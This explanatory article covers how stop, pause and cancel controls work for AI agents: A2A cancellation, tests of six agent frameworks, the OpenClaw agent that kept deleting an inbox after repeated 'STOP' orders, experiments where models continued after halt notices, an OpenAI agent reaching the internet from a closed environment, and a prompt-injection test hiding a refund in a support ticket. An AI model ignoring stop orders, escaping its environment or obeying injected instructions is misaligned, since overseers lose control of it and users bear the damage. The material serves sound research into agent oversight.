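MCP connects an agent to tools, while the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets agents from different companies assign each other tasks. Suppose the shop sends each refund as a separate task to the payment company's agent, which issues four refunds at a time.

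The shop's harness can cancel one of these tasks by sending a Cancel Task request with the task's ID. According to the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the receiving agent attempts to cancel the task and returns its updated state, but success "is not guaranteed". The agent returns an error if it can't find the task or if the task can't be cancelled in its current state, for example because it is already complete.

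In the A2A Protocol's *Life of a Task*, a task can end as completed, failed, canceled or rejected. It then accepts no further messages, so if the user changes their mind about a canceled refund, the shop has to create a new task. The document also lists two "interrupted" states, in which the agent is waiting for information or authorisation. An interrupted A2A task may continue as soon as somebody answers, whereas an interrupted subagent in Hermes has been stopped.

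A2A has no command for cancelling everything at once, as Zhan and colleagues noted in their comparison of stop controls in agent frameworks and protocols. An operator has to list the tasks on each server and cancel them one by one. Tasks from the same conversation can share a context ID, which makes them easier to find. If the 200 refunds share one, the harness can list them in two requests of at most 100 tasks each, then send 80 cancellations. Meanwhile, the payment company's agent keeps paying, and the harness also has to stop its own subagents from creating more tasks.

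Even this reaches only the tasks that the shop can see. If the payment company's agent has asked a bank's agent to make the transfer, that task is on the bank's server, and the payment company has to cancel it.

The harness shouldn't treat a lack of updates as proof that a task has stopped. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1*, a reference for developers, says that if an agent supports cancellation, callers should expect no more updates about a task after cancelling it. The shop would therefore receive no updates whether the refund had stopped or gone ahead.

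### Why a protocol promises only an attempt

A harness can kill its own export script because it controls the machine, but it has no such control over another company's agent. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that A2A treats the other agent as opaque, so the caller doesn't see its tools, memory or plan. The caller has only a description of the agent, a task ID and the task's states. The other company is also unlikely to let outsiders kill its programs, which may be serving other customers.

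Even if the other company cooperated fully, the payment could reach its commit point before the server read the cancellation. The sender can't prevent this by waiting for an acknowledgement.

A protocol also has to work for very different tools. A server that generates images can usually abandon an image at any point, but a server that sends emails may have nothing left to cancel after a few milliseconds. If the protocol required every server to stop on request, many servers would have to break the rule or go without supporting the protocol.

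This explains why a protocol can't guarantee that the work stops, but not why the caller should get no answer. Anduril, a defence company, uses a stricter rule for its own task system. According to Anduril's *CancelTask*, a task that no agent has received yet is cancelled immediately. Otherwise, the agent must either mark the task as cancelled or report that it refuses and give a reason, which it can do even when it can't stop the work.

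### What a caller can still require

The shop's contract with the payment company can require more than the protocols do. The most useful requirement is that the payment company give a final report within a fixed time, such as 30 seconds, on whether each refund was paid, was prevented or has an unknown outcome. The contract should also require the payment company to pass cancellations on to any other agents it uses.

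The shop's harness should keep a record of every cancelled task and continue checking the task's state, even though MCP allows it to discard the record. It has to check before the server deletes its own record, which may happen once the task's stated lifetime has passed. The server may also mark an expired task as `failed`, so a `failed` state doesn't prove that the customer received no money.

Smaller tasks limit the damage when the other side doesn't stop, as they do with Temporal's activities. If each of the four subagents sends one refund at a time and waits for the result, at most 4 more refunds go out after the harness stops the subagents, even if the payment company's agent ignores every cancellation. This requires more messages and slows the job if each refund takes long to process.

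## What agent frameworks did when their stop controls were tested

Companies building their own agents usually start with a framework, a library that provides the agent loop, the tool calls and the controls for pausing or cancelling a run. In July 2026, Khan tested these controls in six open-source frameworks: LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, the OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. In every framework, at least one control let through an effect that a user would expect it to prevent.

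### The four conditions

Khan's standard has one condition for each kind of control:

- **B1, pause:** While a run waits for a person's approval, no effect that the approval is supposed to hold back happens.
- **B2, rejection:** If the person says no, the effect never happens.
- **B3, resumption:** When the run continues, effects that have already happened don't happen again.
- **B4, cancellation:** Once the caller has learned that the run is cancelled, the run has no further effects.

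Khan tested timeouts in the same way as cancellations.

In the test programs, a script makes the tool calls that a language model would make, and the tools write to a log instead of moving money. With a script, the result depends only on the framework. A real model might request two tools together in one run and one after the other in the next, so a framework could pass by luck. Each result was the same in at least three separate environments.

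### How an effect gets past an approval check

Suppose a $400 refund needs a manager's approval, and the agent also emails the customer to say that the money is coming. In LangGraph, this can go wrong as follows:

1. The model requests the refund and the email in the same reply.
2. LangGraph starts a branch for each. Both run in the same superstep, a round of work in which all the branches that are ready run together.
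3. The refund branch reaches the approval check and pauses.
4. The email branch has no check, so it sends the email.
5. The superstep ends, and LangGraph returns control to the shop's program, which asks the manager.
6. The manager rejects the refund, but the customer already has an email promising $400.

Khan calls this a sibling leak, because the effect comes from a branch that runs alongside the paused one. It breaks B1, and also B2 if the manager's "no" was supposed to cover the email. Answering faster wouldn't help, because the email goes out before the manager sees the question. Khan varied the pause from zero to two seconds, and the effect happened during the pause in all 20 runs at each length. In a separate demonstration, a real web request reached its destination 512 milliseconds before the scripted rejection.

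Whether this is a fault depends on what the approval was meant to cover. The refund waited for approval, so a builder who wanted a check only on payments got one. But a manager who sees that the agent is paused will probably assume that all of its work has paused.

To find out which effects still happen during a pause, Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows. Each was a tree of three to eight steps with one approval check in a random position. During the pause, LangGraph carried out all 577 effects that were in the same superstep as the check. It carried out none of the 331 parallel effects due in later supersteps and none of the 363 effects that came after the check on its own branch. A pause in LangGraph therefore prevents new supersteps from starting but doesn't interrupt the current one.

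This lets little extra work through if each step is short. But if the four refund subagents are branches of one superstep, and each loops through the queue, the superstep lasts until the queue is empty. One subagent could pause for approval while the other three pay all the remaining refunds.

The same leak appeared in all five frameworks that can pause for approval before a tool runs, although they schedule parallel work in four different ways. CrewAI can't leak in this way because it has no such pause. It collects a person's feedback only after the tool has run, which is too late to stop a refund.

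Khan argues that a framework with parallel branches has only three options. It can make the other branches wait, which loses some of the speed of parallelism. It can accept the leak. Or it can check each effect just before it happens, as the external gate proposed in the paper does.

### Late effects after a cancellation or timeout

A late effect is one that a stop was meant to prevent but that happens after the system reports that the work has stopped. Khan's cancellation test cancels a run while a tool is busy on a worker thread. The caller learns that the run is cancelled, and then the tool's effect happens anyway. Khan calls this a cancellation orphan, and it occurred in all five Python frameworks. LlamaIndex has its own command for cancelling a run, but the command doesn't reach the thread. An orphan usually causes one late effect, from the tool that was already running.

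Khan found that cancellation worked in LangGraph, Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK when the tool was an asynchronous Python function, which the program can interrupt while it waits. LangGraph.js failed even with asynchronous code, because JavaScript's promises can't be interrupted. The same stop button can therefore work for one payment tool and fail for another, depending on how a programmer wrote the tool, and the user has no way to see the difference.

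The frameworks varied more on timeouts. LangGraph and Microsoft Agent Framework had no time limit for a run, so Khan set one in the surrounding program. In both, and in LangGraph.js, the effect could happen after the caller had received the timeout. LlamaIndex passed, as did the OpenAI Agents SDK with asynchronous tools. The SDK rejected time limits on any other kind of tool, which is useful because the builder discovers the problem while writing the code.

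CrewAI passed only because it reports a timeout after the work has finished, so no effect comes after the report. The caller still waits past the deadline, and the timeout doesn't prevent the effect.

### Effects that happen twice

The resumption test covers a step that takes an action and then pauses for approval. Suppose a step pays a refund and then pauses for a manager to approve a $20 voucher. When the manager approves it, LangGraph resumes by rerunning the step from its first line, so the customer receives the refund twice. LangGraph.js does the same.

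Microsoft Agent Framework and the OpenAI Agents SDK avoid this by saving the results of completed work along with the paused run. LlamaIndex restores its progress from a saved record. Khan couldn't run the test on CrewAI, which can't save the state of a team of agents that has tools.

LangGraph's documentation says that code placed before an approval request runs again when the workflow resumes. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a thread on the forum of LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, a user asked whether putting code there was therefore a mistake. A reply said, "That's not an anti-pattern; it's the contract," and recommended putting work that must happen only once in a separate step. Khan's random workflows support this advice. The step with the approval check ran again in all 1,000 of them, while every completed effect in another step happened exactly once.

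### Results by framework

In the table, "fails" means that an effect happened when it shouldn't have under Khan's conditions. Results for rejections are the same as for approvals.

| Framework | During an approval | Cancelled, tool on a thread | Cancelled, asynchronous tool | After a timeout | On resumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Fails | Fails | Not tested | Passes | Passes |
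| Microsoft Agent Framework | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes, or refuses the time limit | Passes |
| CrewAI | No check before a tool runs | Fails | Not tested | Reports late, and the effect happens | Not tested |
| LangGraph.js | Fails | Doesn't apply | Fails | Fails | Fails |

The results apply to particular releases, including LangGraph 1.2.7, LangGraph.js 1.4.7 and CrewAI 1.15.1. Khan compared two releases only for LangGraph, which behaved the same way in both.

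To see whether a workflow engine would avoid these problems, Khan ran the same tests on Temporal with automatic retries turned off. Temporal passed the resumption test because of its event history, but it did no better on the other tests. A parallel activity completed its effect while another branch waited for approval. An activity without heartbeats produced its effect after the caller saw the cancellation, but the same activity stopped in time when it used heartbeats. An activity that ran past its deadline also produced its effect. Khan doesn't count these results as broken promises, because Temporal doesn't promise otherwise in its documentation.

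### How often models cause a sibling leak

A sibling leak can happen only when a model requests a risky action and another action in the same reply. Khan measured how often models do this with ten tasks, each offering one risky tool and two harmless lookups, running each task 100 times per model. Khan then tested the three tasks most likely to cause a leak on live models connected to LangGraph, again with 100 runs per task.

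| Model | Risky action requested alongside a lookup, ten tasks | Leaks in 300 live runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 26 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek (a different version in each test) | 0% | 0 |

Of the 1,200 live runs, 215 leaked. The rates depended heavily on the task. GPT-4o requested the risky action alongside a lookup in 75 of 100 runs of a cleanup task. It never did so in a transfer task, but Claude did in 34 of 100 runs.

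The provider used to reach a model also affected whether it made parallel requests. Llama almost never did so when Khan reached it through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models. When Khan removed the risky tool, Llama still never requested the two harmless lookups together, so its apparent caution had nothing to do with risk. Through another provider, Llama made the dangerous combination of requests in 57 of the 63 cleanup runs that used the risky tool.

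The effect leaked whenever a model made the parallel request, but Khan's workflow made that almost certain by putting the approval check on one branch and the risky action on another. The 215 leaks in the live runs are therefore mainly a measure of how often models make parallel requests on tasks chosen to provoke them. In the random workflows, every effect placed behind the check on the same branch waited for approval. If a shop puts the check directly in front of the payment tool, that payment should therefore not leak, though other actions in the same superstep still could.

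Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline that Khan didn't write, and recorded 431 turns in which the models called tools. In 71 of those turns, a model requested at least one risky action, but never together with a harmless lookup. Both models tended to look things up in parallel and then act one step at a time.

But GPT-4o requested two or more risky actions at once in 9 of its 52 such turns, which is arguably worse, because approving or rejecting one doesn't hold back the other. Claude never did this. When Khan gave GPT-4o tasks that clearly called for two actions, such as publishing something and announcing it, the model requested both at once in all 500 runs. Tasks that call for multiple risky actions are common in τ-bench, where the reference solutions to 45 of the 115 shop tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks contain at least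 two.

An attacker can also trigger the leak. Khan hid a refund instruction in a support ticket, and GPT-4o requested the refund alongside harmless lookups in 95 of 100 runs, Llama in 19, Claude in 7 and Gemini in none.

These rates will change with newer models. GPT-4o, which produced most of the live leaks, dates from 2024. Builders also can't rely on a model's tendency to act one step at a time as a safeguard, since the next version may not have it.

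### What users have reported

Khan searched the frameworks' public bug trackers and found 13 reports of a pause, resumption or cancellation going wrong. Five concern approvals in parallel branches, six concern repeated work after a resumption, and two concern cancellation. In one of those two, part of a LangGraph workflow did not stop when cancelled. In the other, a LlamaIndex workflow ran to completion after it was cancelled or timed out, even though LlamaIndex passed Khan's timeout test. A pass therefore applies only to the setup Khan tried.

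The five reports about parallel approvals describe mix-ups in how LangGraph matches answers to approval requests. In a typical bug, three tools needed approval at once and LangGraph gave all three requests the same ID, so the user could answer only one. None of the reports describes an action that happened while a person was deciding, so the evidence that sibling leaks happen comes from Khan's tests. Users may not notice such leaks, or may blame the tool, but the leaks may also be rare.

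The 13 reports can't show how common these failures are. They come from only three trackers, mostly LangGraph's, and nobody knows how many runs went well.

### What the frameworks promise

Khan's conditions match what the words "pause", "approve" and "cancel" suggest, but most of them go beyond the frameworks' written guarantees. A maintainer could fairly reply that the software works as designed, as in the forum reply about resumption. That is a good reason not to call the behaviour a bug, but it doesn't help a user who pressed a button labelled "stop".

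Some explanations also make the controls sound stronger than they are. Another reply on LangChain's forum, in *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow*, states that there is no partial interrupt within a run and recommends a separate run for each long task. In Khan's tests, parallel branches finished their current step before pausing, but a reader of this reply could easily conclude that an interrupt pauses the whole run immediately. The advice to use separate runs is still sound, because a harness can pause one without affecting the others.

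Khan is the study's only author and also proposes a product-like remedy for the failures it reports. Khan partly offsets this by providing the test programs and raw logs for others to check. According to AI in Testing Daily's *Cross-Layer Cancellation and Orphaned Execution Fencing in Agentic Testing* (2026), the paper has also appeared in the journal IEEE Access. Khan didn't test closed products, whose internals outsiders can't examine.

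Results from Zhan and colleagues also suggest that the built-in controls are crude, though in a different way. The team tested how the controls of LangGraph and the A2A protocol handled faults that had spread between agents. Those controls either contained at most a third of the faults or kept at most 16% of the work without having to redo it.

### Fixes and changes since the tests

LangGraph's maintainers had acknowledged part of the problem before Khan's paper appeared. In January 2026, they closed three bugs in how parallel approvals reach the right branch, and they have an open issue about a step that asks two questions and runs again after the first answer. Khan also reported that a crash while LangGraph saves its progress can make a completed step run again on one machine but not on another. Several developers reproduced the fault, and three proposed fixes were pending in July.

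Microsoft has since changed how its framework ends programs, according to Releasebot's *Agent Framework Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements. Since version 1.25.0 for Python, from November 2026, the framework ends a one-off shell command's whole process group when the command exceeds its time limit. That group would include the export script's compressor.

Version 1.26.0 followed a week later and covers code that a model writes and runs in Hyperlight, an isolated environment. Cancelling the run now interrupts that code, which also has a default time limit of 30 seconds. It doesn't interrupt functions that the code has called outside the environment. If a model-written script is working through the refund queue, cancelling the run ends the script, but a payment call it has already made continues.

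Both changes reduce orphans, but neither affects what parallel branches do during an approval. Another change, from October, is titled "Preserve concurrent steps across workflow pause", which suggests it saves the parallel branches' work but doesn't hold back their effects.

In the same month as the two Python releases, Microsoft removed a way to cancel from the .NET version. Its built-in support for offering an agent to other companies through A2A now finishes each run and returns a message rather than a task the caller could cancel. Microsoft made the change because it had postponed work on resuming tasks reliably across machines. Builders who want callers to be able to cancel now have to write that support separately.

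## Getting a stop command to take effect

Khan's test programs called each framework's stop control directly, but a person's stop command must first reach that control, and it can fail on the way.

| Where it fails | How | In the refund job |
|---|---|---|
| The person | Someone sees the problem but doesn't act, or isn't allowed to | A clerk notices wrong refunds and waits for the manager |
| The control | No stop button is within reach | The user is on a train with only a chat app |
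| The harness | It treats the stop as an ordinary message and holds it until the agent is free | The parent receives the message at second 500, after the last refund |
| The model | It reads the message and carries on | The parent replies "Understood" and keeps waiting for results |

### Summer Yue's inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, struggled to stop an OpenClaw agent that was deleting email. The agent ran on a Mac mini some distance from Yue, who was giving it orders by phone. It had worked well on a test inbox for weeks, according to Goldman's (2026) Fortune report, *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*. Yue then ran it on the real inbox and told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing without further instruction.

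The real inbox was so large that OpenClaw had to condense the conversation to make room, and it lost the instruction to wait. Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's explanation and describes a screenshot of what followed. At 6:00 pm, Yue asked what the agent was doing, and over the next three minutes wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini, and the deletions ended only after Yue killed all the processes on it, according to a message to the agent quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

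Goldman reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox. It may have deleted less, since one command in the screenshot covered only messages from before 15 February that weren't on a list to keep.

It isn't clear whether Yue's three orders were waiting in a queue or reached the model and had no effect. Both the instruction to wait and the orders to stop were text, so they worked only if the model acted on them. If the harness had required approval for each deletion, condensing the conversation couldn't have removed that rule.

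### Matching stop words in the harness

OpenClaw's harness compares each incoming message with a list of stop phrases before it reaches the model, and ends the run if the whole message matches one. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* lists "stop", "abort", "halt", "please stop" and "stop the agent", among others, and mentions equivalents in languages such as Spanish, Chinese and Arabic. OpenClaw (2026) lengthened the list in a test release whose version number gives the date as 24 February, the day after Yue's post. The release note doesn't mention Yue, but all three of Yue's orders are on the current list.

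Phrase matching works from a phone, needs no special command and gives the same result every time, regardless of what the model would have decided. A user in a hurry, such as one watching an agent delete their inbox, is more likely to type "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" than to remember a slash command, and the harness ignores the exclamation marks.

However, the harness can't determine what a phrase refers to. Suppose the refund agent asks mid-job whether it should also email customers whose requests it rejected, and the user answers "do not do that". The user means only the emails, but the phrase is on the list, so the whole run ends. If the harness paused the run instead, the user could correct the mistake in a few seconds with one more message.

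Requiring the whole message to match a phrase on the list keeps such accidents rare, but it also makes the harness miss real stops. "Please stop the refunds" and "stop, these are the wrong customers" aren't on the list, so OpenClaw treats them as ordinary messages. A harness could instead pause whenever a message contains a stop word, then let the model or the user decide what it meant. It would pause needlessly at "don't stop until they're all done", but for the refund job a needless pause does less harm than a missed stop.

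OpenClaw has a setting that determines how it handles an ordinary message that arrives during a run. By default, it "steers" the run, giving the model the message at the next opportunity between model requests. Two other options hold the message until the run ends. A fourth aborts the run at once and starts a new one.

In the refund job, the default may deliver the message no sooner than holding it would. The parent is waiting for its subagents, and if that wait is a single long tool call, the next chance to deliver the message comes at second 500. Only the fourth setting would get "please stop the refunds" to the parent's model in time.

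Background processes are harder to reach with a stop command. To end one, OpenClaw advises the user to ask the agent to run a kill command, so the stop still depends on the model.

### Leaving the stop to the model

Even a message that arrives promptly may not stop the agent. Munirathinam (2026), in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, tested this with a halt notice that a server could send to any agent using it. The notice is a line in a fixed format, followed by a request that the agent issue no further commands, report what it has done and return control to its operator.

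In the first halt experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini had to check a server's health. They chose their own commands to find out its disk space, memory use, load and busiest programs, and then wrote a summary. The notice arrived after the first or second command, either at the end of the command's output or as a new message in the conversation. Munirathinam ran each version 20 times, 10 with each model.

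No run stopped. The models issued about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the check. The position of the notice affected only whether they mentioned it. When it appeared in the conversation, they always mentioned it, but they tended to finish the job first and then add that someone had asked them to halt.

Munirathinam later repeated the tool-output version with GPT-4o-mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

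| Model | Where the notice appeared | Stopped | Mentioned the notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini | Conversation | 0 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| GPT-4o-mini, second test | Command output | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Command output | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 |

Gemini hadn't simply finished early. Without a notice, it completed the whole check in all 10 runs.

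A model that respects a ban on starting work may still ignore an order to stop. In another experiment, a notice at login told AI agents to stay off the server. GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew in all 20 runs, GPT-4o in 15 and Gemini in 11. GPT-4o-mini, which always obeyed this notice, had never obeyed the order to stop midway. Gemini obeyed the notice least often but was the only model that had stopped midway. Munirathinam suggests that models withdraw more easily before they have begun a task.

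It is partly reasonable for a model to ignore a halt notice in tool output, because attackers hide instructions there. The 20 runs where the notice appeared in the conversation are more worrying, because a user's own orders also arrive there. Still, the task was harmless, so these runs don't show that the models would have kept deleting email.

The models are also old. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may respond very differently, so a builder has to repeat the test with the model they use. Other researchers have found that some models interfere with their own shutdown to finish a task, which is another reason not to make a stop depend on the model's cooperation.

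### Ending the loop in the harness

Munirathinam's last experiment took the decision to stop away from the model. An interceptor, a small program in the harness, scanned each tool result and ended the agent's loop as soon as the halt line appeared, before the model got another turn. Six models from four companies each worked on a simulated task in 20 runs with the interceptor and 20 in which the model could decide whether to stop.

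| Who decided | Runs that stopped | Tool actions after the halt |
|---|---|---|
| The model | 28 of 120 | 195 |
| The harness | 120 of 120 | 0 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash accounted for 20 of the 28 voluntary stops. The other five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, the newest in the test, each stopped in at most 5 of 20 runs. In 60 further runs without a halt line, the interceptor never ended a loop by mistake.

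The perfect score follows from the design, as Munirathinam acknowledges, because the loop can't continue once the interceptor has found the line. The experiment is best read as a check that the program worked with six real models, including when they requested several tools at once.

An interceptor of this kind acts only when a tool returns a result, so, like the stop in Hermes, it can come too late for a script that works through the queue. It also ends only the loop it belongs to, so the refund job would need one for the parent and one for each of the four subagents.

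Taking stops from tool output would also let a customer who knew the format shut down a subagent by putting the halt line in a refund request that the subagent reads. The harness should take a user's stop from a channel that only authorised people can write to, such as a button or the user's own chat messages.

Munirathinam still finds it useful to ask the model to stop first. A cooperative model can take the one step needed to leave things in a safe state, and the notice's ID gives the operator a record of the request. The harness can send the request, wait a few seconds and then end the loop whether or not the model has responded.

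### When users change part of a request

A list of stop phrases doesn't help when the user types "skip the refunds above $100". The model is the natural choice for working out which refunds that covers and what to do about the rest.

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured how well models handle such changes. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks in five web environments, including an online shop, a discussion forum and a map. The agent begins with a request that is incomplete, wrong or too detailed. About 60% of the way through the agent's expected actions, the user adds a requirement, corrects a mistake or withdraws a detail. The agent succeeds only if it fulfills the user's final request.

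After a message added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in about 55% of tasks within 30 further actions, the highest rate of the six models. The others ranged from 23% to 44%. Most successes came within about 10 actions of the message, so allowing more actions helped little.

Receiving the message mattered most for corrections. Agents that never received the correction almost always failed, while Opus passed 50% within about 15 actions of receiving it. The message mattered less for withdrawn details. Agents often reached the right result even if they kept following the old request, so the message mainly saved time.

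The interruptions barely changed how many actions the agents took, but the models wrote more. When the interruption added a requirement, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced an average of 5,595 tokens, or pieces of text, per task instead of 3,896. Opus produced only about 140 more. The increase was generally largest in tasks that failed with or without the interruption, which suggests that much of the extra text went into plans that did not work.

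The models are also older, and the tasks are hard. The comparison runs never received the user's change, so the scores don't separate trouble with the interruption from trouble with the website. The benchmark is easier than a real partial stop in one respect, because none of its changes invalidate work the agent has already done. In a real partial stop, an agent told to skip refunds above $100 may already have paid several of them.

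The earlier recommendation for a bare "stop", to pause first and ask afterwards, therefore suits these changes too. The agent can list the refunds it intends to skip, and the job can resume once the user agrees.

### Alerts and the delay before a stop

Sometimes an automatic alert is the first sign of trouble, and a person then has to stop the agent. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI agent in training reached the public internet from an environment that was meant to be closed. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) summarises the company's incident report. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first got through, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. OpenAI expected the training run to stop automatically, but it didn't. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

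It isn't clear how much of that time the staff spent deciding to end the run and how much they spent ending it. This matters because a slow decision calls for clearer authority, such as a rule that whoever is on duty may stop a run without asking anyone, while a slow shutdown calls for better software.

By November, OpenAI had built that software. *Control Room* describes a central system that connects every job in which a model produces output on the company's research infrastructure, including training, evaluation and data processing. The system halts a job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause it. Model output also stops if Control Room goes down, so an outage can interrupt healthy work but can't leave agents running with no central way to stop them.

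The 35 seconds start at the decision to stop, so Control Room can't prevent hours of hesitation between an alert and that decision. It also stops the model's output but not a payment or script already under way.

Even these short delays matter when an agent works quickly. In 35 seconds, the four refund subagents would complete 12 more refunds and be halfway through another 4. If an alert went off at second 300 and someone took three minutes to acknowledge it, 72 of the remaining 80 customers would already have their money. For work this fast, the alert should pause the job, and the person who receives it should decide whether to resume. The September run shows that an automatic pause can fail, so someone also needs a manual control that works without it.

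### Who may stop an agent

People don't always press a stop button, even when they are allowed to. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an accident in February 2026 at a station near Boston, where a man fell at the bottom of an escalator and got caught in its steps. For more than 20 minutes, riders passed without pressing the marked stop button, which anyone may use. A transit employee then stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

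Perez argues that stopping a machine is an institutional problem as well as an engineering one, and divides it into four questions: what it is technically possible to stop, who has the authority to stop it, what evidence justifies a stop, and whose knowledge counts when people disagree.

In the shop, a customer service clerk may know from complaints that the refunds are wrong but have no access to the agent, while the engineer who can stop it hasn't seen the complaints. If the clerk has to persuade a manager, who then has to find the engineer, the job will be over before anyone acts.

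A sensible rule is to let many people pause the job but only a few resume it. This suits the refund job, where a needless pause does far less harm than a missed stop, but it suits some work less well. Perez notes that an unwarranted stop can injure people on an escalator, and a builder may want to limit who can pause agents whose work is dangerous to interrupt.

Authority to stop something is also of limited use if the control can't stop it separately from everything else. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone until it could restore access in stages. A shop would face the same problem if it wanted to stop only the refunds but all its agents shared one login.

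### Several places to intervene

An agent's work is spread across a model, tools, cloud services and often several companies, so a stop at one of them may leave the others running. Perez therefore proposes a legal duty to maintain a working stop at each site where someone could halt an agent.

Some of these sites are in the agent's accounts, where an operator can revoke its identity and authorisations or narrow its permissions and access to tools. Another is the computing hardware. In the refund job, the shop could withdraw the subagents' access to the payment tool, the model's provider could refuse their requests, and a cloud company could shut down the machine they run on. Each would prevent further refunds, so the others serve as backups if one fails, but none would cancel the email.

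Perez also wants public authorities to have emergency power to order a stop at the infrastructure level, and regulators and independent evaluators to have access to the evidence they need. These powers are meant for dangerous systems, but the same reasoning applies to refund agents. The company that runs an agent may be unable or unwilling to stop it, so someone else needs a control that works.

Perez had two language models from different companies classify about 1,400 reports from the public AI Incident Database to find out how often anybody stops a harmful AI system. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but didn't happen, the reason depended on the kind of harm. With deepfakes, fraud and biased risk scores, someone could usually have intervened, but nobody had clear authority to do so. In incidents involving physical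 harm or agents, the technical means to stop the system were mostly missing.

The 80% comes from a database of harms that people noticed and reported. An agent that someone stopped in time is less likely to appear there, so the figure isn't the failure rate of stop buttons. Many of the reports also concern harms such as deepfakes, where a "stop" may mean taking down a website. The difference between missing authority and missing technology is more useful here than the percentage, since it suggests that agent builders should look first for work their controls can't reach.

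### What the law requires

Perez also examined 40 laws, standards and other instruments on AI from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping. None fully sets out how the parties should coordinate a stop, what they must preserve and when the system may restart.

The best-known requirement is in Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act. It applies to high-risk systems, which legally include many systems used in hiring and credit decisions but probably not an ordinary refund agent. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to interrupt it with a "'stop' button or a similar procedure" that halts it in a safe state. Under Article 26, a company using such a system must also suspend it if the company has reason to think the system poses a serious enough risk. According to Perez, the Act leaves open who may order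 a suspension, what evidence they need and when the system may resume.

American lawmakers disagree about who should decide when to shut down a dangerous AI system. A bill introduced in July 2026 by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would let the secretary of homeland security order that a system be slowed or shut down. Senator John Kennedy's bill would leave that decision with the companies, but Senator Rand Paul blocked it in September, as Stan reports. Giving the government this power would allow a shutdown even when a company refuses to act, but the company is likely to notice a fault sooner and to know what an abrupt stop would break.

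The European wording also doesn't specify how to implement a stop. Suppose a refund agent did fall under Article 14, and its stop button ended the parent and the four subagents but left 76 requests in the queue for the next worker to pay. The agent would have come to a halt, but a regulator could reasonably question whether it was in a safe state.

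## Blocking actions that land after the stop, and dealing with half-finished work

Even after a stop ends every agent's loop, a payment call on a forgotten thread can still go through, as the framework tests showed. It is difficult to find every piece of code that might still pay, and easier to put a check, known as a fence, in front of the payment itself. The fence blocks actions from stopped work, whichever thread, subagent or worker sends them.

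### How a fence works

Suppose only one small program at the shop, its payment service, has the password for the payment company, so every agent has to send its refund requests through that service. For each job, the service stores an epoch, a number that goes up whenever someone stops the job. Every refund request includes the epoch that was current when the harness queued the request.

1. At second 0, the refund job starts with epoch 7. The harness writes 7 on all 200 requests.
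2. At second 299.8, refund 121 reaches the payment service. Its number matches the current epoch, so the service passes it to the payment company.
3. At second 300, the user types "stop". The harness tells the payment service to raise the epoch to 8.
4. At second 300.4, refund 122 arrives with a 7. The service refuses it and records the refusal.
5. At second 300.9, the payment company pays refund 121.
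6. On Monday, a colleague starts a worker that takes request 125 from the queue. It still carries a 7, so the service refuses it too.

The fence can't stop refund 121, which had already passed the check, so the harness has to wait for its result before reporting that the job has stopped. Each request should carry its own epoch number. If each worker instead wrote the current epoch on the requests it took, Monday's worker would write 8 on request 125 and the refund would go out.

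The idea comes from distributed locks, which let several computers take turns changing the same data. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes a program that gets a lock, freezes until the lock expires, then resumes and writes its data anyway. The remedy is a fencing token, a number that increases each time a program gets the lock. If the frozen program has token 33 and another program has since written with token 34, the storage system rejects the late write. Hazelcast, a data platform, includes a lock that works this way.

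Kleppmann also explains why the subagents can't do the checking themselves. A subagent could check the epoch at second 299.9, freeze for two seconds and then pay. Network delays can cause the same problem, and in one incident at GitHub they held up messages for about 90 seconds. The payment service should therefore use a single database transaction to check the epoch and record the refund as sent. Raising the epoch then comes either before or after that transaction, and the harness can get a complete list of the refunds that passed.

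With a lock, as in Kleppmann's example, the storage system receives token 34 when the second program writes. After a stop there may be no second program, so the harness has to send the new number itself, and the job isn't fenced until every service it can use has confirmed that number. A fence at the payment service doesn't block emails, so the program that sends them needs its own check.

### SoundGate

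Khan built a general version of this check, called SoundGate. It is a separate program that an agent's tools must ask before they do anything outside the agent system. A short wrapper around each tool describes the intended effect and goes ahead only if SoundGate releases it. SoundGate makes these checks in order:

| What SoundGate finds | What it does | What this prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Someone has cancelled the run | Refuses the effect | A late payment from a thread that outlived its run |
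| It has already released this effect | Refuses it as a duplicate | A second payment when a step runs again |
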